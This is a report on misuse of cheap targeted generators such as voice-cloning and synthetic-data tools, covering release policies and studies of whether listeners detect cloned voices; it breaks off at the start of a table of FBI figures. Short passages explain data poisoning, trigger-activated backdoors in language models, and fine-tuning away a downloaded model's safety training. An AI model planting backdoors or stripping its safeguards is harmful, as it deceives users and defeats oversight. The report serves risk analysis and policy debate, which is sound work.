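# Misuse risks of cheap, targeted synthetic-data generators

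## How generative models produce tailored samples from a few examples

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the material it was trained on. In this report, a targeted generator is a generative model that a user steers with a few examples or a short description to produce many samples of one person, style or claim. For example, a user can supply a few seconds of speech to get any number of recordings in one person's voice, some photographs to get images with one person's face, or a one-line description to get text supporting one claim.

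Most uses are ordinary. Companies want a consistent voice for their telephone agents, and AI developers want training examples for tasks where real ones are scarce. People who want to deceive or harm others can use the same ability, and four terms recur in the debate about this misuse.

Impersonation means using generated material to copy a real person's voice, face or writing without their consent. For example, a caller might clone someone's voice to get money from that person's relative, or a teenager might put a classmate's face on a sexual image.

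Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker does not need access to the developer's computers. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, so publishing the right pages may be enough.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning its training data. It appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model behaves normally on other prompts, so the backdoor is hard to find by ordinary testing.

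Amplification means turning one message into many versions, perhaps with different wording for different audiences or under different names, so that it reaches more people or looks more widely held than it is.

### Pretraining and the two ways to steer a model

Large models start with pretraining. The developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token in a huge, general body of material and adjusts its parameters slightly after each error. For a language model, tokens are words or fragments of words. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine what the model does, and a large model usually has billions of them.

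Pretraining explains why a few examples can be enough. A speech model trained on many speakers has already learned what a voice is and how English sounds, so a new recording only has to specify one voice within the range the model can already produce.

A generative model's output can be tailored to a few examples through conditioning or fine-tuning. In conditioning, the user includes the examples in the request, as when someone pastes three of a colleague's emails into a chatbot and asks for a fourth in the same style. No training takes place, so the model's parameters stay the same and the next user's request starts from the same model. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. This changes the parameters, and afterwards the model produces the style without any examples in the request.

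Conditioning takes seconds and no technical skill. Fine-tuning takes computing time, a prepared dataset and some way to alter the model, but it can give better results. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) noted that GPT-3 performed passably from examples in the prompt and significantly better after fine-tuning. GPT-3 is an old model, and the gap may not be as wide for current ones.

### Cloning a voice by conditioning

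Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model that the French company Mistral released in March 2026, is an example of conditioning. *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's parts in enough detail to trace how it processes a recording from start to finish. The user supplies the text to speak and a reference clip, a short recording of the speaker that the model imitates. The clip can be as short as three seconds. According to Mistral's documentation page, *Text to Speech*, users of its service can save a voice for later or send a one-off clip with a single request.

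First, an encoder compresses the clip. Voxtral uses audio with 24,000 measurements a second, which the encoder reduces to 12.5 frames a second, each described by 37 tokens. One of these, the semantic token, comes from a vocabulary of 8,192 and mostly carries what the speaker is saying. Mistral's researchers trained it to match the internal states of Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The other 36 are acoustic tokens, each with 21 possible levels, and they carry how the speech sounds. A three-second clip becomes roughly 1,400 tokens, which take up about 800 bytes.

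The main model, with 3.4 billion parameters, then reads the tokens of the clip followed by the tokens of the text. Much like a language model continuing a document, it predicts the semantic token for the next frame of speech, adds it to the sequence, and repeats this until it produces an end-of-audio marker. Mistral built this model from Ministral 3B, one of its text models.

The semantic token alone would not give a recognisable voice. For each frame, a smaller model of 390 million parameters therefore fills in the 36 acoustic values, using a technique called flow matching. It starts from 36 random numbers, which we can call *x*, and moves them in eight small steps towards values that fit the voice and the words:

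*x*(next) = *x* + *v*/8, where *v* = 1.2 · *v*(with context) − 0.2 · *v*(without context)

Here *v* is the direction of movement. The smaller model computes it twice, once with the main model's internal state as context and once with that state blanked out. Subtracting a little of the second result pushes the sound away from generic speech and towards this speaker saying this sentence. The weight of 1.2 is a compromise. Higher weights improved most automatic scores, but in Mistral's internal listening tests they made the speech follow the reference clip too closely and miss the emotion implied by the text.

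The acoustic values, each rounded to one of 21 levels, go back into the main model as input for the next frame. A decoder that mirrors the encoder then turns the finished tokens into a sound wave. On a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip, the system responds in about 70 milliseconds when given a ten-second clip and 500 characters of text.

None of this changes the model's parameters. The model learned to copy voices during pretraining, from examples that each contained a reference recording of a voice, the transcript of a second recording, and the second recording itself. Only errors on the second recording counted, so the model improved by taking the voice from the first. Mistral then trained the model on pairs of better and worse outputs, which made the speech clearer in most languages but changed its likeness to the speaker by no more than 0.01 on an automatic similarity score.

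Mistral reports that listeners preferred Voxtral's voice clones to those of a commercial rival, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, 68.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues took recordings of two well-known speakers in each of nine languages and had both systems read 60 texts. Native speakers then compared the two results without knowing which system had made which, judging likeness to the reference clip, naturalness and expressiveness. Each pair had three listeners, according to Mistral's launch notice, *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The preference for Voxtral varied widely by language. It was 87.8% for Spanish, 60.8% for English and 49.4%, effectively a draw, for Dutch.

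Listeners compared two synthetic voices, not a clone and the real speaker, so the 68.4% figure doesn't measure how many people the clone would fool. Mistral also ran the test and chose the competing model, and The Decoder's *Mistral's first open-weight TTS model Voxtral clones voices from three seconds* pointed out that ElevenLabs had a newer model, v3, by then. The automatic scores, which compare numerical voiceprints and give 1 for a perfect match, do include v3. On one set of English texts, Voxtral scored 0.786, against 0.484 for v3 and 0.489 for ElevenLabs Flash. Voxtral was weaker at acting, and in a separate comparison of stock voices reading emotional lines, listeners preferred it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS only a little over a third of the time. I think the results support a narrower claim than the headline, that a fairly small model copied voices from short clips at least as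 well as an established paid product did.

Voice cloning from short clips has limits. In October 2026 Mistral announced a successor family, *Voxtral 3*, which offers a "Pro Voice" option for customers who find basic cloning insufficient. This option needs 30 minutes of audio and is meant to reproduce a speaker's emotional range and style as well as the sound of the voice.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

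Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter of a model, which requires a lot of memory and storage when the model is large. Hu and colleagues used the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Fully fine-tuning it took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, and each fine-tuned version took up another 350 gigabytes of storage.

Their alternative was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Much of a neural network consists of matrices, large tables of numbers by which the model multiplies its input. If *W* is one of these, LoRA freezes it and learns a correction:

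*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*B* is tall and thin, *A* is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as *W*. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million parameters. With a rank of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original count. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged at first and changes only through training on the new examples.

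This saving limits the correction to changing the model's behaviour in only a few independent directions (at most 16 here). Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a capable model to a narrow task needs no more than that, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was sometimes enough, although the full matrix had a rank of 12,288. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the language tasks they tried, but harder tasks may need a higher rank.

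A rank-four correction to only some of GPT-3's matrices shrank the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell to 350 gigabytes. Users can add the correction to the original weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as before, and subtract it to switch to another version. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, still starts from frozen weights and a pair of small matrices.

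Hu and colleagues worked on language models but noted that the principle also applies to other neural networks with the same kind of layers. Hobbyists now train such adapters for image models, sometimes on a few photographs of one person's face. An adapter is small enough to share on an ordinary website, but users still need all the weights of the same base model and the hardware to run it.

### From a few records to a whole dataset

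A language model can write one phishing email or legal question on request, but if it writes a hundred thousand from the same prompt, they tend to repeat the same few ideas. NeMo Data Designer, a free tool from NVIDIA, varies the request to produce more diverse samples. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, recommend against simply telling a model to be diverse.

The user describes the dataset as a table. Some columns draw values from a list or a statistical distribution. Others hold a prompt with blanks, which the tool fills with those values before it sends the prompt to a language model. In one worked example, one column picks an audience (developer, analyst or student), another picks a goal (definition or comparison), and the prompt asks for an answer that suits both. That gives six prompts. Adding ten topics and five tones would give 300, and the model can answer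 each one many times.

A user doesn't need any real data. The simplest example in the paper is a list of five languages and one sentence asking for a casual and a formal greeting in whichever language comes up. A user with real records can use them as seeds. The Japanese company NTT DATA expanded 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, about 300 for each original, using a collection of fictional Japanese people generated by NVIDIA. After the company fine-tuned its model on the result, the model's accuracy on questions rose from 15.3% to 79.3%.

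Much of the method's variety comes from these fictional people, or personas, which keep a developer's training data from all sounding alike. The American collection has a million of them, with ages, schooling and places of residence that follow census statistics, and more than 560 occupations. A propagandist could use the same collection as a list of audiences.

Before a full run, the user generates a small preview, looks for faults and revises the design. During the run, ordinary software and other language models check the output and discard what fails. In a project on database queries, these checks kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidates. Greco and colleagues caution that generated data is weakest where it can't be checked automatically, and accuracy is often hard to check. Someone who wants a thousand versions of a false claim doesn't need to check accuracy, since the text only has to be plausible.

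A synthetic document is text that a language model writes to serve as training data. Pretraining already routinely includes such documents, with rewritten web pages commonly supplying between tens of billions and trillions of tokens. NVIDIA's tool alone has helped produce about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Data poisoning is therefore a concern for generated text as well as for text that developers collect from the web.

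Greco and colleagues acknowledge that pipelines like theirs can produce persuasive text, phishing-like messages, biased personas and datasets for "harmful automation", and that people may mistake generated records for real observations. Their remedies include tracking where data came from, reviewing it for bias and privacy, and restricting access to sensitive pipelines, all of which the user must carry out. The tool is open-source and works with whatever language model the user connects, including one on the user's own machines, so any refusal to write phishing emails will most likely come from that model.

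### What a sample costs

At its launch, Voxtral TTS cost $0.016 per 1,000 characters of text. Five minutes of speech is about 4,500 characters, so it cost roughly 7 cents, and a thousand such recordings would have cost about $72. *Voxtral 3* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the successor at $13 per million characters, which lowers the cost of five minutes to about 6 cents.

Those are retail prices. Liu and colleagues found that one H200 chip serving 32 requests at once could produce 1,431 characters of speech a second. At the same speaking rate, that is about 95 hours of speech for every hour the chip runs. Cheaper speech does not reduce a fraudster's other expenses, such as finding victims and getting them to pick up the phone.

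### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's service, where the developer can check or refuse requests. Mistral offered Voxtral TTS both ways. The downloadable version had a licence that barred commercial use, and it included several ready-made voices but not the encoder that turns a new clip into tokens. Le Recul's *Voxtral 3* (2026) found that the public could not download any of the Voxtral 3 models, and Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, noted that this broke with every earlier Voxtral release.

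Whether a developer hosts a model or releases it for download affects which release safeguards it can use, meaning measures taken before or at publication to limit misuse. A hosted service can require a consent check, which tests whether the person being copied has agreed to it, and can close accounts. It can also watermark everything it produces with a hidden statistical or acoustic signal that software can recognise, and attach provenance metadata, which is signed information in a file that records how it was made. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer see their requests or take the files back. Users can also fine-tune the model, using LoRA if they can't afford anything larger, and so may be able to undo restrictions that the developer trained into it.

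Not every published model makes matters worse, because the relevant measure is marginal risk, the harm a released model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. For example, when Mistral released Voxtral TTS, ElevenLabs customers could already clone a voice for a fee.

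## Three views on publishing such models

Developers and researchers disagree about how much existing tools should count in a decision to publish. Some would withhold a targeted generator, or choose who gets it, because nobody can recall a published file and users copy people who never agreed to it. Others would publish openly and fight the harm where it occurs. A third group would publish once the developer has built in safeguards. Developers can also combine these approaches, as Mistral did when it published part of Voxtral TTS and withheld the rest.

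### Holding the model back

Supporters and opponents of open publication agree that it is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defends open-weight models but acknowledges that users can go on sharing the file after websites stop offering it. Limiting the download to approved people may not help for long. In March 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked. Because a developer who waits can still publish later but cannot undo publication, uncertainty about the size of the harm is a reason to wait.

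The effect of delaying publication depends on how a technical ability turns into harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, traced this path for voice cloning. Criminals must first learn that the ability exists and believe that it will help them. They must then turn it into something they can use, which is easier if they need only a program and not a machine-learning engineer. Outside conditions also affect how useful the ability is. In the United States at the time, for example, a cloned voice was more useful because callers could easily fake a relative's phone number. Finally, the proceeds must justify the effort, or the criminals will drop the method.

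Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet, because access to a technology widens over time and generally can't narrow again. They are replying to developers who point out that nobody has misused a model yet. The ability may be useless to criminals, or they may start using it once someone turns it into an easy-to-use product. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions on video in real time, had existed for three years without becoming such a product, and its inventors had kept their code private. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of a product made harmful use vastly less likely.

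Ovadya and Whittlestone also objected to treating release as a yes-or-no choice. A developer can release a ready-to-run program, a trained model, source code, training data or only a paper. It can release them at once, after a fixed delay, after someone else has replicated the work, or in stages. It can give access to everyone, to applicants it approves one by one, or to organisations that have passed an audit. They did not recommend any one approach, but their list is still the best guide to what "holding back" can mean. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes from February to November, and according to Kapoor and colleagues it found no evidence of misuse in that time. Two large companies have since chosen options from the list for voice cloning.

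Microsoft made the firmer choice. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a speech model that imitates a speaker from a reference clip of a few seconds. Twenty native speakers of American English rated its clones of 40 audiobook readers. The clones scored 4.61 out of 5 for likeness to the reference clip, while other genuine recordings of the same readers scored 4.13. The raters found the two about equally natural. The clones presumably scored higher on likeness because people vary from one recording to the next, while the model copies the clip it has. Results were more mixed for 60 speakers with a range of accents. Clones made from a three-second clip did about as well as genuine recordings, but those made from a ten-second clip scored 4.26 at best, against 4.74 for genuine recordings.

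Microsoft says on its project page, *VALL-E Family*, that it has no plans to put the model into a product or give the public access. The page still said so in July 2026. For real-world use, Microsoft says there should be a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voices, and a second model that detects the synthetic speech. Its position therefore leaves open a later release, once both safeguards are in place.

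Microsoft withheld the model but published the method. The model was trained on 16 data-centre chips with 50,000 hours of audiobooks from a public collection, and the components that turn sound into tokens and back were free to download. Training on a fifth of the data gave nearly the same results on the audiobook test. Another laboratory could plausibly rebuild the model from this, though a telephone fraudster could not. Ovadya and Whittlestone would say that Microsoft avoided a product hazard (software that people with little skill can use directly) but left some data hazard (details that help people who already have technical skill).

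OpenAI restricted access instead of refusing it. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) announced Voice Engine, which clones a voice from a 15-second clip. OpenAI had developed it in late 2022 and already used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the company had first planned to offer cloning to as many as 100 developers but cut this to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators, artists and industry experts. Those partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. They could not build tools that let individual users make their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

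OpenAI set the limits because it considered the risks serious, particularly in an election year, and wanted society to have time to prepare. It urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity and called for policies to protect people's voices. In a later post, *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, OpenAI gave raising awareness as an aim of the preview. Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that publicity can also give an idea to criminals who had not thought of it, but added that technology platforms and phone companies may not build defences without some public concern.

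More than a year after the announcement, BGR noted that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine. OpenAI has since moved from a closed trial to controlled sales of a similar product. In October 2026 its developer documentation listed custom voices made from a recording, available only to eligible customers who go through the sales team. Each customer organisation can make at most 20 such voices, and the speaker must record a set sentence of consent. Any paying developer can generate a voice from a written description, without a recording. The documentation does not mention Voice Engine, so it is unclear whether the product uses the same model.

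The main weakness of restriction is that it binds only the developer who adopts it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem. When OpenAI announced its preview, Fortune (2024) reported that several start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of them to the general public. Two years later Mistral was selling voice clones made from three-second clips. Restriction probably delays imitators longest when a model is well ahead of its rivals and expensive to copy. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 language models would have cost around $6 million at 2024 rental prices. That cost keeps out most imitators, but many could copy a model that needs only sixteen chips and a public collection of audiobooks.

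The argument from consent is less vulnerable to this problem. If a rival's customers already copy people without asking, one more developer makes less difference but still doesn't have permission. Evidence that the added fraud is small will not persuade someone who holds the first view mainly because of consent.

### Publishing openly and fighting harm where it occurs

Kapoor and colleagues state the second view most fully. The 25 authors include academics and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, among them Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, though they wrote in their own names. They object that critics blame open-weight models for harms that people could already cause by other means, and that lawmakers may burden open developers as a result. They do not claim that every model is safe to publish.

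Kapoor and colleagues argue that access to a model's weights lets people do things they can't do through a hosted service. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to a supplier. Researchers can look inside the model, repeat an experiment years later, or switch off its filters to study toxic speech. Much of this work helps defenders. Researchers have used open models to develop watermarks for generated text and to find attacks that also worked on closed models, so the developers of those models could learn of the weakness. Openness also spreads the power to decide what a model may say, which otherwise rests with a few companies. Kapoor and colleagues concede that some of this research also needs the training data, and that nobody has measured most of the economic benefits.

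Restricting a model keeps it from people it could help. One of OpenAI's early partners was a hospital group whose doctors restored a young patient's voice after a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for a school project. OpenAI had only around ten partners in 2024, so few other patients could have had the same help that year.

Holders of this view also stress that harm depends on use. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about software that searches for security flaws. A company checking its own code and a criminal checking someone else's may send a hosted model identical requests, so a developer who sees every request may still be unable to tell them apart. Similarly, a request to clone a woman's voice saying "I've had an accident, please call me" could come from a film-maker or a fraudster. The bank that receives an unusual transfer order, or the platform that hosts the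 audio, often knows more about the use than the developer does.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step framework, adapted from threat analysis in computer security, for finding out how much a release adds to existing danger. The voice-fraud examples below are illustrative.

1. Name the threat. The assessor sets out who would misuse the model, with what resources and by what method. A lone fraudster who phones pensioners in a grandchild's voice is a different threat from an intelligence service that fakes a minister's.
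2. Establish the existing risk without open-weight models. Fraudsters posed as relatives in trouble long before they could clone a voice, so the assessor needs to know how often this happened and how much the victims lost.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work. These can be technical, such as a bank's checks on unusual transfers, or legal, such as fraud law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The assessor asks what the model lets people do that they could not do before, or that current defences would miss. The comparison may be with older technology or with a hosted version of the same model. In the second case the assessor has to examine the hosted safeguards and not simply assume that they work.
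5. Ask how easily defenders can respond. A family can agree on a password, and a bank can drop voice identification. Open models may themselves help to build detectors.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. An estimate may depend on how quickly models improve, or on whether criminals adopt them.

An assessor therefore needs to estimate the harm both with and without publication, allowing in each case for how defenders respond. Much of the public argument covers only the harm with publication.

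Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to grade seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The study on voice-cloning scams, by Ovadya and Whittlestone, clearly identified the threat and its own assumptions but only partly covered the other four steps. In particular, it barely compared open publication with closed models or other technology. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. That caution applies here, since Ovadya and Whittlestone set out to describe release practices, not to measure harm.

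The framework can also weigh against publication. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for security flaws to be low, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. Open models can be fine-tuned on one person and then used by people with no expertise. They still did not recommend trying to withdraw the general image models, which run on an ordinary laptop or phone and have spread too far. They wanted action against versions tailored for abuse and against the people who distribute the images. This is the most consistent form of the second view, since it accepts that a release did harm and seeks a remedy other than withdrawing the model.

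*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists the framework's six steps among the main contributions to the debate. But Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework alone isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

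Its treatment of substitutes can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers each publish a slightly better voice model. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the one before, yet together they may have taken the public from clumsy imitations to perfect ones. Ovadya and Whittlestone had called this the slow drip problem, where research advances so gradually that nobody can say which step was dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines, so an assessor could compare the tenth model with a world in which none of the ten existed. But a developer deciding about one release has little reason to make that comparison.

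There are now more substitutes than when Kapoor and colleagues wrote. xAI, for example, lets customers in the United States, except in Illinois, upload an audio sample and use the cloned voice immediately. Such services lower the marginal risk of the next voice model and make it less likely that one developer's restraint will protect anyone. However, the substitute for an open-weight model is often a hosted one, where the company can still close an account, so the two are equivalent only if the hosted model's safeguards are weak.

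### Publishing with safeguards

People who hold the third view accept that criminals will get some cloning tool and that publication has benefits. They want to make misuse slower, more expensive and easier to trace. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed four measures for systems that can impersonate people. The developer can require consent from the person copied, watermark the output, keep a central record of every alteration, and avoid deliberately making fakes hard to detect. They wrote that no measure is perfect and that each is a layer in a "defense in depth".

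A made-up example shows why layers appeal. If a consent check, a content filter and account monitoring each stop half of all attempts, and each fails independently of the others, then the share that gets through is

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

Three mediocre safeguards would stop nearly nine attempts in ten if each worked independently of the others. On a hosted service, someone who gets past the consent check still faces the monitoring. But someone who has downloaded the weights may be able to bypass all three safeguards at once by running the model without the developer's software.

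Safeguards can help even when a determined person could bypass them. Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that misuse lasts only if it is worth the effort, so an extra day of work per victim may deter fraudsters with thin margins. People who misuse a tool on a whim, such as teenagers making fun of a classmate, may give up sooner. A well-funded propaganda agency would probably carry on.

The work usually starts with an assessment of misuse. Google said in 2019 that before sharing research it reviewed the potential for abuse, weighed the scale of the benefit against the harm, and considered how unusual the work was and what could reduce the risk. Testing comes next. OpenAI said it would use the results of its Voice Engine trial to decide whether and how to release the model widely. The developer then sets restrictions. For its current custom voices, OpenAI requires the consent recording and the sample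 to come from the same person, forbids children's voices and tells customers to leave watermarks and provenance metadata in place.

Documentation tells the next user what the developer has done and left undone. Kapoor and colleagues strongly recommend it for open-weight models, because developers and users have not settled who is responsible for what, and each may assume the other is handling safety. After release, the developer monitors use and responds to abuse, but this step is largely missing once people run a model on their own computers. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies hosting open models know which ones their customers use, so developers might arrange some monitoring with them.

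Academic researchers go through a lighter version of this process when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and other matters. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators or datasets collected from the web. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and add a justification. Under the guidelines, such models should come with safeguards for controlled use, such as usage rules, access limits or safety filters. NeurIPS acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and that many papers don't need any, and asks authors only for an honest effort.

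A separate question covers a paper's effects on society. Its guidelines include a distinction that matters for targeted generators: authors need not mention that a general method for training neural networks could help someone make deepfakes faster, but they may reasonably be expected to consider deepfakes if their work improves the quality of generated media. Suggested remedies include restricted release and publishing defences alongside attacks. The checklist is better than nothing because it makes authors think about misuse before publication, but it does not require them to show that a safeguard works.

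One completed checklist shows how researchers reason about this in practice. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, set out to create fictional people who vary as widely as real people do. Language models tend to make everyone polite and agreeable, which doesn't help a company that wants to know how an angry or unusual customer will react to its product. The researchers wrote programs that turn a one-line description, such as customers of food-delivery apps in London, into a varied population. Each program first assigns each person a position on a few scales, such as budget or diet, and then has a language model fill in the details.

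They improved the programs by automated trial and error. One language model rewrote the code, another answered questionnaires as the resulting characters, and the search kept the versions whose characters gave the most varied answers. This took about three days and 25 million requests to Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model. The researchers then compared 100 of the characters with 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test. The characters covered 63% of the range of human answers, compared with 52% for a collection of fictional Americans based on census statistics.

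Paglieri and colleagues acknowledge that the programs could help someone create bots or run disinformation campaigns, and that overcoming the models' politeness brings out hostile and antisocial characters. They answered yes to the safeguards question. "We release only generator code, not new models or data," they wrote, and the code depends on existing language models with their own safety policies. They also say the program's first stage is a natural place to add a filter, because a developer can reject an unwanted character before the model writes it up.

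This reasoning is sound for anyone who connects the code to a hosted model. Google or another provider can still refuse a request or close the account, and the release adds no new ability to write text. The reasoning is weaker for a user who connects the code to an open-weight model, as the researchers did. That user can fine-tune away the safety training and, because the licence lets anyone change the code, delete any filter from the first stage. The search was the most demanding part of the project, and its results are in the code, so a propagandist doesn't have to repeat the three days of computing. It is unclear how much this adds. Paglieri and colleagues found that simply asking a model for varied people mostly produces stereotypes, so a program of some kind helps. But an AI coding assistant rewrote their starting program in one attempt, without the long search, and that version covered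 54% of the human range in the personality test.

Kapoor and colleagues object to making safeguards a legal duty. If the law held developers responsible for everything users do with a model, or required a watermark that survives every alteration, open developers could hardly comply. The third view could then have the same effect as the first. Supporters of the third view might reply that a developer who can't offer any working safeguard for a dangerous model has a good reason not to publish the weights.

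The table sets four releases against Ovadya and Whittlestone's menu. In each case the developer chose a different part to keep.

| Work | What the public can get | What the developer kept or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | Paper and audio samples | The trained model |
| Voice Engine, 2024 preview (OpenAI) | Preset voices | Voice cloning, open to about 10 developers |
| Voxtral TTS (Mistral) | Weights and preset voices, plus cloning as a hosted service | The encoder for new clips |
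| Persona Generators (Paglieri and colleagues) | The program code | Nothing essential, since users supply the language model |

### The facts in dispute

The three views differ partly over values, such as how much a person's control over their own voice is worth and how much power over speech a few companies should have. Evidence about fraud won't settle those questions. But the views also rest on different expectations about four matters of fact.

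The first question is how much harm a cloned voice or a copied writing style adds to impersonation. Cases of fraud with cloned voices show that criminals use the tool, but not how much harm it adds. The second view would be weaker if victims of cloned-voice calls paid more often, or lost more, than victims of strangers who simply claim to be a relative on a bad line. If they don't, the case for withholding voice models rests mostly on consent.

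Another question is how much material an attacker needs to poison a model. If a few hundred documents are enough, poisoning is a serious danger, but a patient person could write them by hand, so a targeted generator adds little. If the attack takes millions of documents, the generator may make it possible. Evidence that poisoning takes few documents therefore strengthens the case for checking training data more than the case for withholding generators.

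The effect on beliefs depends on whether the cost of writing is what has limited propagandists. They also need accounts, an audience and a way to get past a platform's moderators. A thousand versions of a false claim that reach the same few readers may change no more minds than one version would. But if tailoring makes each message more persuasive, a generator could help even a campaign that already has all the text it wants.

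The third view, publishing with safeguards, works only if the safeguards last, and their durability may differ between open-weight and hosted models. If a competent hobbyist can remove a safeguard from downloaded weights in an afternoon, it offers little protection, and the developer must again choose between the first two views. The same safeguard could still work well on a hosted service, where the developer can repair it after each failure.

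## Does copying a voice or a writing style make fraud more successful?

Researchers have used listening experiments to test whether people mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker. Evidence on whether cloning a voice gets fraudsters more money is weaker, because it comes mostly from complaints and criminal cases, where nobody knows what the victim would have done if the caller had sounded different.

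### How often people take a clone for the real speaker

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran two experiments with 604 listeners in total. They used ElevenLabs' instant cloning service to clone the voices of 220 native English speakers living in the United States, using two recordings per speaker. Listeners heard clips that averaged 5.4 seconds.

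In one experiment, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything. The clones were still less convincing than real recordings. About 59% of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one person, but only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone.

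The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, compared with 50% from guessing, but also called 32.6% of the real voices artificial. Half the clips in the experiment were clones, so a listener who called a voice artificial was right about 65% of the time. If only one phone call in a hundred used a clone, someone trying to detect fraud with the same error rates would be right about 2% of the time when they called a voice artificial.

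Listeners seem to be better at telling cloned voices from real ones when the speech is longer and less formal. The journal version of *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* describes a follow-up in which 30 new listeners judged 25 clips. Median accuracy was 57% for sentences read from a script, 77% for unscripted speech and 83% for clips of a speaker reading out a question and then answering it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the sample was too small to separate the two effects. The researchers suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking by asking open-ended questions. This may stop working, since a fraudster can connect a language model to a fast voice model and answer questions in real time.

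In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) gave the cloning software more speech, about four minutes from each of 40 people. Fifty British listeners then heard one sentence in each real voice and each cloned voice. They judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, and with them some cues that listeners might have used. They argue that a deceiver would also discard bad output, but a deceiver has no reason to clean up the real voices.

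Lavan and colleagues also tested voices that ElevenLabs had invented from a description of age, gender and accent. Listeners judged only 41% of these to be human, a lower rate than for the company's clones of real people. The clones also made listeners more likely to doubt real speakers. Listeners judged the same 40 real recordings to be human 81% of the time when the fakes were invented voices, but only 62% of the time when the fakes were clones.

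People can still tell real faces and voices from AI-generated ones to some extent. In a newer experiment, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*) found that participants did significantly better than chance with both. How well people do probably depends on the speaker and the software. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025, *Finding the Human Voice in AI*) note that voice clones often fail to reproduce the rise and fall of a speaker's pitch.

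These experiments didn't test phone calls from loved ones. Barrington and colleagues recruited speakers and listeners online, so the listeners were judging strangers. A mother who has heard her daughter for decades might notice an error that a stranger would miss. But the participants had nothing to do except listen closely to the voice, unlike someone who has just heard that a relative is in danger. The experiments show that a clone from a cheap service can pass as a real person, and often as a particular person, but they can't show how many people would pay.

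### What the FBI's figures can and can't show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total. The table shows the figures for all complaints and for three types of fraud, including the average loss per complaint. Business email compromise is fraud in which someone poses as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked account, to redirect a company's payment. Confidence and romance fraud includes calls from fake relatives in trouble.

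| Type | Complaints | Losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses mentioning AI | Average loss, all | Average loss, mentioning AI |
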